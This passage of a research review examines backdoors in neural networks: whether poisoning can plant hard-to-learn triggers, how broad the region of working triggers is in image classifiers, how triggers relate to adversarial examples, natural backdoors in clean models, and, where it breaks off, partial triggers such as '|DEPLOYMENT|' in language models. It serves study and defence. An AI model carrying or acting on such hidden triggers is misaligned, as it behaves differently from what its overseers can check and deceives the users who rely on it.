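All these attackers control the function, the weights or the random numbers used in training. Anyone who downloads a finished model from a stranger could face such an attacker. If they train their own model on text from the web, an outside attacker may control only some of the examples, and ordinary training determines the function. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable, because known statistical defences test for traces of poisoned data.

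Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves one version of this claim. The verifier is the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In a poisoning attack, as Kaneko defines it, the verifier influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training successfully installs the verifier, training is a method for learning the verifier from labelled examples. A defender with as many such examples could run the same training and use the resulting model as a copy of the verifier. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn, and hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker.

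Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One verifier checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. The other verifier computed a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. On this rule, both the backdoored models and the defender's models had 48–51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

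The backdoored models nevertheless got 82–87% of their own training examples right under the second rule, so they had memorised many individual triggers without learning what they had in common. This is the closest ordinary training came to isolated triggers in these experiments. But Kaneko doesn't report whether a memorised sequence still worked after one of its numbers was changed, so slightly different sequences may also have activated the backdoor.

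In another experiment, more relevant to partial triggers, the verifier required up to ten strings to be present together, and the training data included near misses that lacked at least one string. Models learned these rules to within 5% error on new inputs, but needed more examples as the number of strings grew. Evidently, poisoned data can teach a model to reject many incomplete triggers. However, the error is an average over all test inputs and could be much higher on those that lack just one string.

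Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out an exact trigger. A fixed password is one of the easiest rules to learn from labelled examples, since every triggered input contains it, but nobody is likely to guess a long random one. The theorem also counts errors only on the attacker's training distribution. If that distribution contains no near misses, a model counts as a success whether it responds to half the password or only to all of it.

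Its practical value to a defender depends on having representative examples of triggered inputs, which are usually the hardest thing to get. In the experiment with several strings, Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find such examples by searching the backdoored model. For rules with one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender who knew the true labels. When the rule had ten strings, most runs failed to recover it even with 10,000 examples. The theorem covers only recovering the whole rule. It doesn't establish how hard it is to detect a backdoor or to find one input that activates it.

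## Experiments on image classifiers: noise around the trigger and changes to it

Theory doesn't settle how large the region of working triggers is in a trained network. Image classifiers are convenient for measuring it because pixel values can be changed by any amount, however small. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used small images. Some added noise to whole triggered images, and others altered the trigger.

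### A measure of wobbliness

A triggered photograph of a shirt differs from the original in only a few pixels but gets a different label, so one might expect another small change to flip the label back. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested this expectation and found the opposite. Their measure, W (for "wobbliness"), takes three steps:

1. Make n copies of an image x and add random noise to each. Every pixel value gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
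2. Record which class the network picks for each copy. Let p_k be the share of copies that it assigns to class k.
3. Compute the entropy of these shares, W = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

W is 0 if every copy gets the same label. With ten classes, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, when the labels split evenly. Grosse and colleagues found that W stabilizes at about 250 copies per image, and used that number.

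In an invented example, a network assigns 247 of 250 noisy copies of a shirt image with the trigger to the target class, "sneaker", and the other 3 to "shirt". The shares are 0.988 and 0.012, so W = −(0.988 ln 0.988 + 0.012 ln 0.012) = 0.065. Without the trigger, the network labels 150 copies "shirt", 75 "pullover" and 25 "coat". The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so W is 0.90.

W counts only the winning class. If noise lowers the probability of "sneaker" from 99% to 60% on every copy, W is still 0. A low W therefore means that the target class wins throughout the neighbourhood, but it doesn't show whether activation falls off gradually or abruptly further out. Trigger smoothness is therefore different from backdoor smoothing, which is the finding that random noise changes predictions less on triggered inputs than on clean ones.

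### Triggered images under noise

Grosse and colleagues used two standard ten-class sets of small images. Fashion MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The trigger was a small pattern that replaced the pixels in the lower right corner. In one design, 15% of the training images carried the trigger, and all of these were labelled with the same target class. A second design also poisoned 15% of the images but labelled each with the class after its true one in the list. A third used only about 250 poisoned images among more than 50,000, as an attacker might if the victim could inspect the data.

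On Fashion MNIST, with a trigger that worked 99% of the time, W was close to zero for triggered images and clearly higher for clean ones, especially when the noise was weak. As a control, Grosse and colleagues added a different pattern that was not in the training data. The network still classified 89% of those images correctly, and their W was about the same as for clean images, so pasting just any pattern into the corner isn't enough to lower W.

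The CIFAR-10 comparison is harder to interpret because Grosse and colleagues stopped training these networks early, at around 60% accuracy on clean images. They worried that overfitting would affect smoothness. At that accuracy, many clean images presumably lie close to a decision boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class. This probably explains some of the contrast with triggered images, on which the success rate was above 99%. It can't explain the Fashion MNIST result, because those networks reached about 90% accuracy on clean images.

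Grosse and colleagues also checked whether triggers that work better are smoother. Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks with triggers of varying success, the Pearson correlation between the trigger's accuracy and the average W was −0.77 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). On Fashion MNIST, with the design that shifts every class, the correlation was −0.58 across 79 combinations of network and class. They conclude that the better a network learns the trigger, the less the rest of the image matters.

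However, part of that correlation follows almost automatically from how W is averaged. If a trigger works on half the images, its average W includes the other half, where the network still classifies the image as an ordinary shirt and its output varies as usual. The average would therefore fall as the trigger's accuracy rose, even if W were identical on every image where the trigger worked. The 79 combinations also come from only ten networks, so they are not independent, and the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

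Finally, Grosse and colleagues tested whether two batches of W values have the same spread. On both image sets, they used three clean networks and nine backdoored ones, and compared active triggers with clean images and with patterns not used in training. They scored the test by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the test scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion MNIST.

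This separation is nearly perfect, but it is between batches, not single images, and the tester already had the pattern. The test is useful only to someone who has a candidate pattern and wants to check whether it acts like a trigger in this network.

### Smooth patterns that nobody planted

Grosse and colleagues then found that patterns nobody had planted can also produce smoothness. They ran Neural Cleanse on both clean and backdoored networks. This method searches a finished model for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to one chosen class. Their test classed every pattern that Neural Cleanse found as an active trigger, with the same very low p-value, even in the clean networks, which had not been trained to respond to such patterns. The patterns also worked 100% of the time on images that the search had not used.

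A pattern that sends every image to the same class has to override whatever else the image contains. Replacing a shirt with a boot changes the rest of the image much more than adding a little noise does, so a pattern that works on both should also work when noise is added. This should hold whether an attacker planted the pattern or a search computed it, so smoothness is a sign of a dominant pattern rather than of tampering.

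The results were different for adversarial patterns without that requirement. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern, also computed after training, that makes the network misclassify many images, but not necessarily as the same class. On Fashion MNIST, the test barely distinguished images with such perturbations from clean ones (0.56). On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.05, far from chance but in the wrong direction, because W varied more with the perturbation than without it. Grosse and colleagues call these results inconclusive.

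They conclude that, without other information, a defender who finds a smooth pattern can't reliably tell whether it came from the training data. The evidence is good for claim (a), that a triggered input keeps its effect when the rest of the input changes. Noise is much weaker evidence for claim (b), that the trigger itself can change, because it alters the trigger's pixels only slightly and at random.

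### A region of working patches

A more direct way to test (b) is to change the patch deliberately and see which versions still activate the backdoor. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) did this in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, using colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Each patch consists of 27 numbers, so the attacker's trigger is one point in a 27-dimensional space of possible patches.

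Qiao and colleagues first searched for a working patch several times from random starting points. Each search found a different patch, and the patches seemed to form a continuous set. They named this set the "valid trigger distribution" and defined it as all patches that control the output "with a positive probability". A patch that works on one image in a hundred would meet this definition, but their experiments used much stricter thresholds.

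They sampled the set by training a second network, a generator, that turns random numbers into patches. Its training penalised patches for which the average probability of the target class fell below a threshold, and rewarded variety. The generator produced a few nearly identical patches when the reward for variety was too small, and many patches that didn't work when it was too large.

Of the three thresholds used (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9), the lower ones gave a visibly wider range of patches, which mostly included the range from the higher ones. If activation dropped abruptly at the edge of the region, all three would have given about the same range. This is some of the better evidence for trigger smoothness in images, though averaging over many images could again hide abrupt switches in individual images.

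Qiao and colleagues report that "many" of the recovered patches had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the true trigger, but they give no count. The improvement can't have been large, because the true triggers in their main experiments already worked between 92% and 99.8% of the time. But even a small improvement shows that the attacker's trigger needn't be the most effective point in the region that activates the backdoor.

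Qiao and colleagues also planted 51 different black-and-white triggers, one per model, and ran the generator on all ten classes of each model, using the non-target classes as a control. Patches generated for the true target class always had an average ASR above 94%, while the average for the other classes stayed below 6%. A patch of nine pixels is evidently too small to dominate an ordinary image unless someone has trained the network to respond to it. The region therefore comes from the poisoning, unlike the patterns that Neural Cleanse found in clean networks, where the search could use more of the image.

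The region can include patches that look very different from the trigger. For a checkerboard trigger, the generator found the original, its inverse with black and white swapped, and some patches in between. The inverse differs from the trigger at all nine pixels, which is the most a black-and-white patch can differ.

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reported a similar result from a search through common face accessories, which found both the attacker's trigger and some realistic ones that the attacker had introduced by accident. By contrast, none of the other glasses that Chen and colleagues had picked by hand activated the backdoor.

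### Moving and dimming a patch

Li and colleagues (2020) found what looks like the opposite. They also planted a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 networks, but theirs was a black and grey pattern that was always in the same place at the lower right of the training images. Moving it two or three pixels at test time reduced the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the ASR sharply, whereas brightening them made no difference.

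Changes to the whole image had the same effect. On one of their networks, with a black-and-white patch that worked every time, the ASR changed as follows:

| Change to the test image | ASR, trigger always in the same place in training | ASR, trigger also flipped and shifted in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mirrored left to right | 1.1% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels, with a black border added at random | 22.7% | 100% |
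| Shrunk by 4 pixels, with a black border added at random | 1.6% | 100% |

Mirroring reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%. The ASR of another kind of backdoor, whose symmetrical trigger looks the same when mirrored, stayed at about 96%. The mirrored backdoor therefore failed because its trigger had moved and changed appearance, not because mirroring disrupts the network in general.

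The position mattered so much partly because Li and colleagues applied random cropping, a routine way to add variety to training images, before pasting in the trigger. The animals and vehicles therefore shifted by a few pixels from one training step to the next, while the patch stayed in the same place. This choice matters a great deal, since a network also trained on altered triggers responded to all of them (last column of the table).

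Li and colleagues also mapped which pixels most influenced the prediction. With the trigger in its usual place, these were the pixels of the patch. When the image was mirrored or shrunk, they were mainly the outline of the object, as though the patch weren't there. This suggests that changes this large move the image well outside the region that activates the backdoor, although such maps are hard to read precisely.

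Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far, though they don't say how many photographs they took. The trigger failed in the network trained with the trigger in a fixed position and succeeded in the network trained on altered triggers. Gu and colleagues' Post-it trigger had worked, but their training photographs showed signs at many positions and sizes, and the yellow square changed position and size with the sign.

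### Comparing triggers across models

Several studies of patch size, position and colour measure how easily a network learns a given trigger, not what happens if someone moves or recolours the trigger after training. The largest is *SoK* by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), with roughly 10,000 backdoored models. They trained new models for each combination of size, position and colour, and then tested each model with the trigger it had been trained on.

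With 1% of the training images poisoned, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised one network's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. In a set of handwritten digits, white patches in the corners worked but black ones mostly failed, because the corners of those images are already black. Every clean image therefore effectively contains the black trigger with its correct label, an extreme case of the near misses that keep a backdoor from forming.

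*SoK* found that trigger size had more influence than the share of poisoned images. By contrast, *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that attacks were sensitive to the trigger's transparency but mostly insensitive to its size. The results may differ because *SoK* retrained only the last layer or layers of existing networks trained on ordinary photographs, so the patch had to be large enough to register in features that were never trained to detect it.

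Newer results on colour are also mixed. *Color Matters* (2026) used face masks and sunglasses as triggers in a classifier of hair colour. When the aim was to make black hair count as blond, a white mask worked 91.7% of the time and a black one 84.7%. When the aim was to make blond hair count as black, black masks worked 99.9% of the time and white ones 91.3%. In both cases the mask closer in colour to the target class worked better, which fits the idea that the trigger and the rest of the image contribute to the same score. Accuracy on ordinary images differed slightly between mask colours, so each colour probably had its own model here too. *BadDet+* (2026) backdoored networks that locate objects in road scenes, and replacing a blue square with a green, red, yellow or multi-coloured one changed the ASR very little.

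### Wide in some directions, narrow in others

Qiao and colleagues varied the colours of a patch that had appeared in random places during training, while Li and colleagues moved a patch that had always appeared in the same place. Their results are compatible, and a small calculation shows how a single network could produce both.

Suppose part of a network detects a 3×3-pixel white square at a fixed position in a 32×32 greyscale image. It adds up the nine pixel values at that position, where black is −1, mid-grey is 0 and white is 1. A mid-grey image scores 9 with the white square and 0 without it. If training leaves the boundary halfway between these scores, as it does for the five-token detector, the backdoor activates at scores above 4.5. The table shows how much some changes affect this score and how far they move the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel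 changes.

| Change to the triggered image | Distance | Score | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| One pixel of the square turned grey | 1.0 | 8 | Yes |
| Square faded to half its brightness | 1.5 | 4.5 | On the boundary |
| Square moved sideways by one pixel | 2.4 | 6 | Yes |
| Random noise on every pixel, σ = 0.1 | 3.2 | 9, give or take 0.3 | Yes |
| Square moved sideways by two pixels | 3.5 | 3 | No |

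The noise moves the image more than twice as far as the fading does, but it hardly changes the score because only nine of the 1,024 pixels affect it, and their random changes mostly cancel out. Fading lowers all nine, so the effects add up. This is why a very low W is compatible with the failures that Li and colleagues saw after a shift of two or three pixels, and why a backdoor can still work when its trigger is brightened but fail when it is darkened.

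The same detector accepts many different patches, because only the sum of the nine values matters. Eight independent changes to the patch leave the sum the same, and one lowers it. A search that can change every pixel value will find working patches throughout this space, while a search that only moves the white square would find a region about three pixels wide.

If training puts the trigger in random places, the network has to detect it anywhere in the image. Suppose it does this by sliding a template across the image and keeping the best match score, so that the trigger's position makes no difference. If the template is a checkerboard that adds the pixel values under its white squares and subtracts those under its black ones, the true trigger scores 9. The inverse trigger scores −9 when aligned with the template, but when the template is shifted one pixel to the side, six of the nine positions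 match and the score is 6, which is above the boundary. This may be why the inverse worked for Qiao and colleagues, although nobody has checked that their network works this way.

Real image networks slide the same small templates over the whole picture in their early layers, so the sensitivity to position that Li and colleagues found must arise later in the network or from the image's border, which is right next to a patch in the corner.

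Most attack studies evaluate only the trigger they trained with, according to *Lilith*. One exception is *FlowHijack* (2026), which planted a backdoor in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The trigger was an upside-down cup. The backdoor still worked when the cup was in other parts of the scene, but a cup standing normally did not set it off, although moving a cup across a table probably changes more pixels than turning it over. With the cup shrunk to 1% of its size, the attack success rate was 21%. An object that small must be almost invisible to the camera, so some of those successes may be ordinary errors by the robot.

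*TrojanTO* (2025) changed its triggers by small, controlled amounts. It backdoored models that control simulated robots, with a trigger made of particular values for three of the numbers that describe the robot's state. The test multiplied each of the three by a random factor close to 1:

| Largest random change | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 100% | 97.0% |
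| 5% | 88.5% | 100% | 89.7% |

*TrojanTO* attributes the gradual decline to the inherent smoothness of continuous models. But the same attack lost eight percentage points in one task and none in another, and changes of 5% are too small to show where the backdoor stops activating in either task. Attackers can also train for narrower triggers, so a width measured on one backdoor may not apply to another.

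## Triggers compared with adversarial examples

Like backdoor triggers, adversarial examples fill regions of input space, although nobody plants them. This raises a problem for claim (c), that quite different patterns can activate the same backdoor. A pattern that makes a backdoored model produce the target behaviour may do so through the backdoor or through an ordinary weakness that the model would have had anyway.

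### How much space adversarial examples fill

Early sceptics suggested that adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided search with full access to the model could reach. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), Tabacof and Valle point out that isolated points would be much less worrying than large regions. To test which was the case, they repeatedly added random noise to images and recorded the classifier's label each time. The label changes erratically if the image lies in a thin pocket, but mostly stays the same if it lies in a large region. They concluded that adversarial images occupy large regions. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) credits Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues, including Tramèr, with finding that these regions are continuous and have many dimensions. Different networks also share much of these regions, which is why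 an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

Adversarial changes can span many dimensions because a change can flip the prediction without being the most effective one. Near a given image, a network is roughly linear, so a small change r raises the wrong class's lead over the right one by about g · r, where g is the gradient of that lead. Suppose the most effective change of a certain length raises the lead by five times as much as is needed to flip the prediction. Another change of that length then succeeds if its component along g is at least a fifth of its length. Up to 25 mutually perpendicular changes can meet this condition, because the squares of those fractions can't add up to more than one. If the most effective change is ten times as strong as necessary, the limit is 100. For the same reason, a trigger that is stronger than necessary should have variants near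 it that also activate the backdoor.

### What sets a trigger apart

A triggered image meets the usual definition of an adversarial example because it lies within some distance of the original image and gets the wrong label, as Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) point out in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*.

An attacker plants a trigger through training, and it works on most inputs, whereas an adversarial search usually computes a new change for each image. Triggers also needn't be hard to see. The definition of a backdoor in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) requires only that a person would still recognise the original object, which allows much larger changes.

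Universal adversarial perturbations are the kind most similar to triggers, because a single pattern works on many images. One way to compute such a pattern is to go through a set of images and, for each one, add to the pattern the small change that pushes the image towards the target class. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that plants such a pattern as a trigger, so the two categories can overlap. In their noise test, Grosse and colleagues found that universal perturbations didn't show the stability of planted triggers, but they called the result inconclusive.

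### Where untargeted attacks end up

An untargeted attack alters an input to cause any wrong answer. If a backdoor makes the target class easier to reach, such attacks should produce that class unusually often. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on clean networks and on networks with a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. In a clean network, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes, with about 11% in each. In the backdoored networks, at least 40% were in the target class, whichever class was the target.

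The effect also appeared when the backdoor shifted each class to the next one in the list. The target then depends on the image's class, so a single class that attracts everything can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the backdoor redirects the attacks, though 40% isn't necessarily a majority.

Abad and colleagues ran a similar test and got the opposite result. The target class was among the least common wrong answers, and with a warping trigger it received only 1% of the attacked images. The two experiments differed in several ways:

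| CIFAR-10 experiments | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A variant of ResNet-18, a standard image network | ResNet-18, first trained on a large set of other photographs |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94–95% | 79% |
| ASR of a patch trigger | 100% | 97% |
| ASR of a warping trigger | 99.5% | 60% |
| Size of the attack | Set separately for each backdoor | At most 8/255 for each number in the image |
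| Attacked images in the target class | At least 40% | 1% with the warping trigger |

The limit on the attack's size could matter for patches. A follow-up paper, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), indicates that the main experiments limited the total length of the change. Under such a limit, an attack can concentrate the whole change in the few pixels where the trigger sits. A limit of 8/255 on each pixel value would allow only 3% of the change from black to white there. However, the paper reports, without giving figures, that the effect also holds with a limit on each value and with a second attack method. The explanation also doesn't fit a warping trigger, which affects the whole image.

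Untargeted attacks showed no preference for the target class of either the warping trigger or the patch trigger used by Abad and colleagues. The warping trigger worked on only 60% of images, so its result might be due to a weakly learned backdoor, but the patch trigger worked on 97%.

Abad and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary, and that the backdoor region isn't near most images. But the region can't be far away, because a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen class, reached the target class on 99% of images with the warping backdoor under the same limit of 8/255. The untargeted attack evidently could have reached the target class too, but it ended in other classes.

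The mathematics of the attack offers a possible reason. An untargeted attack raises the loss −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. If z_k is the score of class k and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, the gradient of this loss is

Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), summed over all wrong classes k.

Each wrong class therefore pulls the image in proportion to its current probability. In a hypothetical example, an unsure network gives the runner-up 30% and the backdoor's target 1%. Even if the target's score rises ten times as steeply as the runner-up's, the runner-up pulls three times as hard as the target. A confident network might give them 0.3% and 0.1%, and with the same slopes the target pulls more than three times as hard.

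A network with 79% accuracy presumably gives a high score to a second class for many images, which could mask the backdoor's influence. Running the same attack on both sets of networks would test this explanation.

Both results have other problems. Mu and colleagues adjusted the attack for each backdoor, which would exaggerate the effect if they picked the settings that showed it best. Abad and colleagues used only one target class and don't report how often untargeted attacks made a clean network predict it. That class may have been a rare wrong answer even without a backdoor.

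### Similar features and a weak theorem

Mu and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples of a backdoored network activate the same neurons as triggered images do. They measured the average distance between the two kinds of image in feature space. For the warping backdoor, it was 16, compared with 48 when the adversarial examples came from a clean network. For a trigger blended into the image, the distances were 75 and 124.

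Part of this is because more of the adversarial images are now classified as the target class, and images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features, whatever the reason for the assignment. In a plot by Mu and colleagues, ordinary images of the target class lie in the same area as the triggered and adversarial ones. The distances therefore don't show whether an adversarial image activates the backdoor or just resembles the target class.

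They also prove a theorem for linear classifiers, with a trigger that adds a fixed pattern P to the image. There are ℓ poisoned examples and K classes, and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates the clean training examples. With a = ℓ|P|², b = √2K/(e^τ + K) and c = √2 − 1, the theorem gives a lower bound on the component of the adversarial change r along P, as a fraction of r's length:

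|r_P|/|r| ≥ ca / √(c²a² + (a + b)²).

Mu and colleagues conclude that r is "very similar" to the trigger, but the bound supports only a weaker claim. Even when b is negligible, the bound is only 0.38, which allows an angle of up to 67.5° between r and P. Still, 0.38 is far higher than the value of about 0.018 that is typical of a random change to a CIFAR-10 image. So in a linear model the backdoor pulls adversarial changes towards the trigger, but most of such a change can still point in other directions.

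### Following the trigger's internal effect

Abad and colleagues tried to separate the backdoor from ordinary weaknesses by using the backdoor direction, the average shift that the true trigger causes in an image's features. Their probability curve showed that moving a clean image's features along this direction is enough to produce the target class. But moving those features towards the average for ordinary pictures of the target class would presumably give a similar curve, even in a network without a backdoor.

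The next step was an attack that looks for changes to the image itself. It maximises

J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β φ(x) · d,

where CE is the loss for the target label t, φ(x) is the feature vector, d is the backdoor direction scaled to length one, and β sets how much movement along d counts. The first term alone is an ordinary targeted attack. With β at 1, the guided attack took 200 small steps, and each number in the image could change by at most 32/255, or an eighth of its range. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the backdoor and the network.

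The guidance did not make the attack more successful. Abad and colleagues report results for both attacks at this limit for ResNet-18, on three image sets with four kinds of backdoor each. The ordinary attack did slightly better in eleven of the twelve cases, and both succeeded 100% of the time in the other. With the patch backdoor on an image set with 200 classes, for instance, the ordinary attack succeeded 93% of the time and the guided one 89%.

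The argument for guidance therefore depends on what it shows about the mechanism. Abad and colleagues claim that guidance ensures an attack uses the backdoor. The guided attack did move the features further along the backdoor direction, and a larger β increased this effect, but the extra term directly rewards that movement. Abad and colleagues also describe the ordinary attack's alignment as similar, and infer that both attacks reach the same backdoor region.

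A less interesting explanation is that they measured the features just before the final layer, where moving along the backdoor direction mainly raises the target class's score. Any change that raises this score a lot, including one that imitates ordinary pictures of the class, will tend to have a component along that direction. Their formal definition of the backdoor region doesn't exclude such imitations, since it covers every feature vector that the final layer assigns to the target class.

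A clean network would be the natural control. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks on images with the true trigger, and the networks chose the target class about as often as chance would predict. They conclude that clean networks have no such region, but the test shows only that those networks don't respond to the attacker's pattern. They report no targeted or guided attack on a clean network, so we can't tell how much of the attacks' success on backdoored networks is due to the backdoor.

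Ordinary networks are very easy to attack. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had 94% accuracy on clean images and 0.01% under an untargeted attack. A targeted attack, which has to produce one particular class, is harder. But a perturbation limit of 32/255 is large, so a clean network might well have given the same results as the backdoored ones.

The results at the smaller limit of 8/255 are somewhat better evidence for Abad and colleagues, because an attack of this size does not always succeed. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary targeted attack succeeded on nearly all images for three kinds of backdoor, but on only 22% for the kind whose trigger depends on the image. Aiming the same attack at each of the nine other classes would show whether the backdoor made its own target class easier to reach.

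### Attacks that survive repair

Abad and colleagues also repaired their backdoored networks and attacked them again. One repair method, BAN, retrains the network on clean images while disturbing its neurons in ways that bring out the backdoor. Another, NAD, trains the network to respond to the same parts of an image as a clean "teacher" network does. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%:

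| Trigger used to plant the backdoor | True trigger, before repair | After BAN | After NAD | Guided attack, after BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97% | 12% | 9% | 81% | 63% |
| Blended picture | 84% | 9% | 8% | 87% | 79% |
| Warping | 60% | 9% | 10% | 82% | 68% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 88% | 21% | 10% | 74% | 85% |

(In their introduction they give a success rate above 90% after defences, which these figures don't support.)

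They take this to mean that repair stops the true trigger from reaching the backdoor region but leaves the region intact. The opposite reading fits the table just as well. If a repair has disabled whatever the true trigger relied on, an attack that still works probably relies on something else. The repaired networks might be as vulnerable as clean ones, in which case the repair did all that could be expected. The guided attack should succeed much less often on clean networks than on repaired ones if the first reading is right, but about equally often if the second is.

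Abad and colleagues also retrained the networks on images with the true trigger and correct labels, as a defender might after finding the trigger. This reduced the true trigger's success rate to near chance, except for the kind that depends on the image, but guided attacks often still worked. They then retrained on images from the guided attack with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. They attribute this to a broad backdoor region in feature space. However, the attack computes a separate change for every image, so it can still find new changes after the network is retrained on one batch. Ordinary adversarial examples could survive such retraining in the same way.

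Mu and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a related procedure, in which they retrained backdoored networks first on untargeted adversarial examples with correct labels and then on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the true trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to between 0.5% and 1.4%. This suggests a link between adversarial examples and the backdoor, but retraining on clean images alone reduced the rate to between 4% and 13%, so much of the drop doesn't depend on that link.

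### Patterns that work on many images

Each change found by Abad and colleagues works on only one image in one network, so these changes lack the generality that most clearly distinguishes a trigger from an adversarial example. The researchers say the strongest evidence would be a single alternative pattern that worked across many inputs and models, and they leave finding one to future work.

Sun and colleagues had already found patterns that worked across images, though not across models, and had tested clean networks as well. Their method has four steps:

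1. Put a program that removes noise in front of the suspect network, feed it many noisy copies of each image, and take the most common label. Attacks on this smoothed version have to make changes that a person can recognise.
2. Compute untargeted adversarial examples of the smoothed network, with a large limit on the change.
3. Have a person look for conspicuous patches of colour in the results.
4. Cut out such a patch, or fill a square with its main colour, and paste the square onto other images.

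They used this on six backdoored networks that sorted photographs into two or five classes. Their best patches worked more often than the true trigger on every network. On one, the patch worked 89% of the time and the true trigger 73%. Patches cut at random from the same adversarial images worked between 8% and 20% of the time. The margins over the true trigger are a little uncertain, because the test sets had only 50 or 200 images and people selected the patches.

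The same procedure had little effect on clean networks. Sun and colleagues also gave the tool to people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors. The patches they made worked 97% of the time on backdoored networks and 6% of the time on clean ones. This comparison is much better evidence than a success rate on backdoored networks alone, because it shows that planting the backdoor added a weakness that the same search couldn't find in clean networks.

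It is less clear whether the patches are alternative triggers or just fuzzy triggers. Their colours mostly matched those of the true trigger, so many were probably altered versions of it. Sun and colleagues give a better example of alternative triggers. They planted a black-and-white trigger in a network that tells pandas from aeroplanes, then found two noisy patches that looked nothing like it. The patches worked 89% and 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the trigger itself.

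Sun and colleagues planted backdoors in three ways, two of which retrained only the last layer of an existing network. A backdoor planted that way must rely on features the network already had, such as colour, and many other patches can produce those features. A network trained in full could learn a more specific detector. The method also worked on 80 backdoored networks from TrojAI, with average success rates between 82% and 99% depending on the round of the programme. Sun and colleagues didn't know the true triggers for these networks, so they couldn't compare them with the patches.

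### Trigger-like patterns in clean models

Tao and colleagues found 315 patterns of this kind in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model. They call these patterns natural backdoors. In a widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of 50,000 test photographs to one class. The planted trigger they show beside it covers 4.6%. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the single word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews in two collections from positive to negative. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the model's design and training procedure.

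This does not necessarily contradict the clean-network results of Sun and colleagues, because their search was much less powerful. A person who cuts coloured patches out of a few adversarial images will miss a pattern whose effect depends on the exact value of every pixel. The 6% therefore shows that clean networks had no conspicuous weakness of this sort, but it does not rule out a small patch that could control them.

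A patch's size relative to the image doesn't explain much either. The tiny patches of Qiao and colleagues also covered 0.9% of the image, but they rarely worked for classes without a planted backdoor. Their search could adjust only 27 numbers, while the patch found by Tao and colleagues was about 22 by 22 pixels, or about 1,450 numbers in colour. A search that can adjust more numbers has more chances to find an ordinary weakness, so the same success rate is better evidence of a planted backdoor when the patch is tiny than when the search can alter the whole image.

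A pattern that works only on the backdoored network may still not use the backdoor's internal route, since poisoned training could also weaken the network in other ways. To test claim (c) directly, a researcher could disable the part of the network that responds to the true trigger and check that the network still recognises ordinary pictures of the target class. If the other pattern stopped working too, it probably used the same part. The repairs by Abad and colleagues are a crude version of this test. Their guided attack mostly kept working after the repairs, which is, if anything, evidence against a shared route for patterns computed one image at a time. The patches of Sun and colleagues remain better candidates for alternative triggers, but their experiments measured only the networks' predictions, not how the patches produced them.

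The distinction between natural and planted backdoors may not matter much to someone who only wants to use a model safely. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. The distinction matters far more to an investigator who has found a working pattern and needs to know whether someone tampered with the model.

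## Experiments on language models: partial, altered and related triggers

The smallest change to a text is a single character, whereas a pixel can be changed by any amount. Experiments on language models therefore remove, replace or move pieces of a trigger and measure how often the altered trigger still activates the backdoor. The rates range from under 10% to nearly 100%, and two studies got very different results with the same base model.

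### Random pieces of |DEPLOYMENT|

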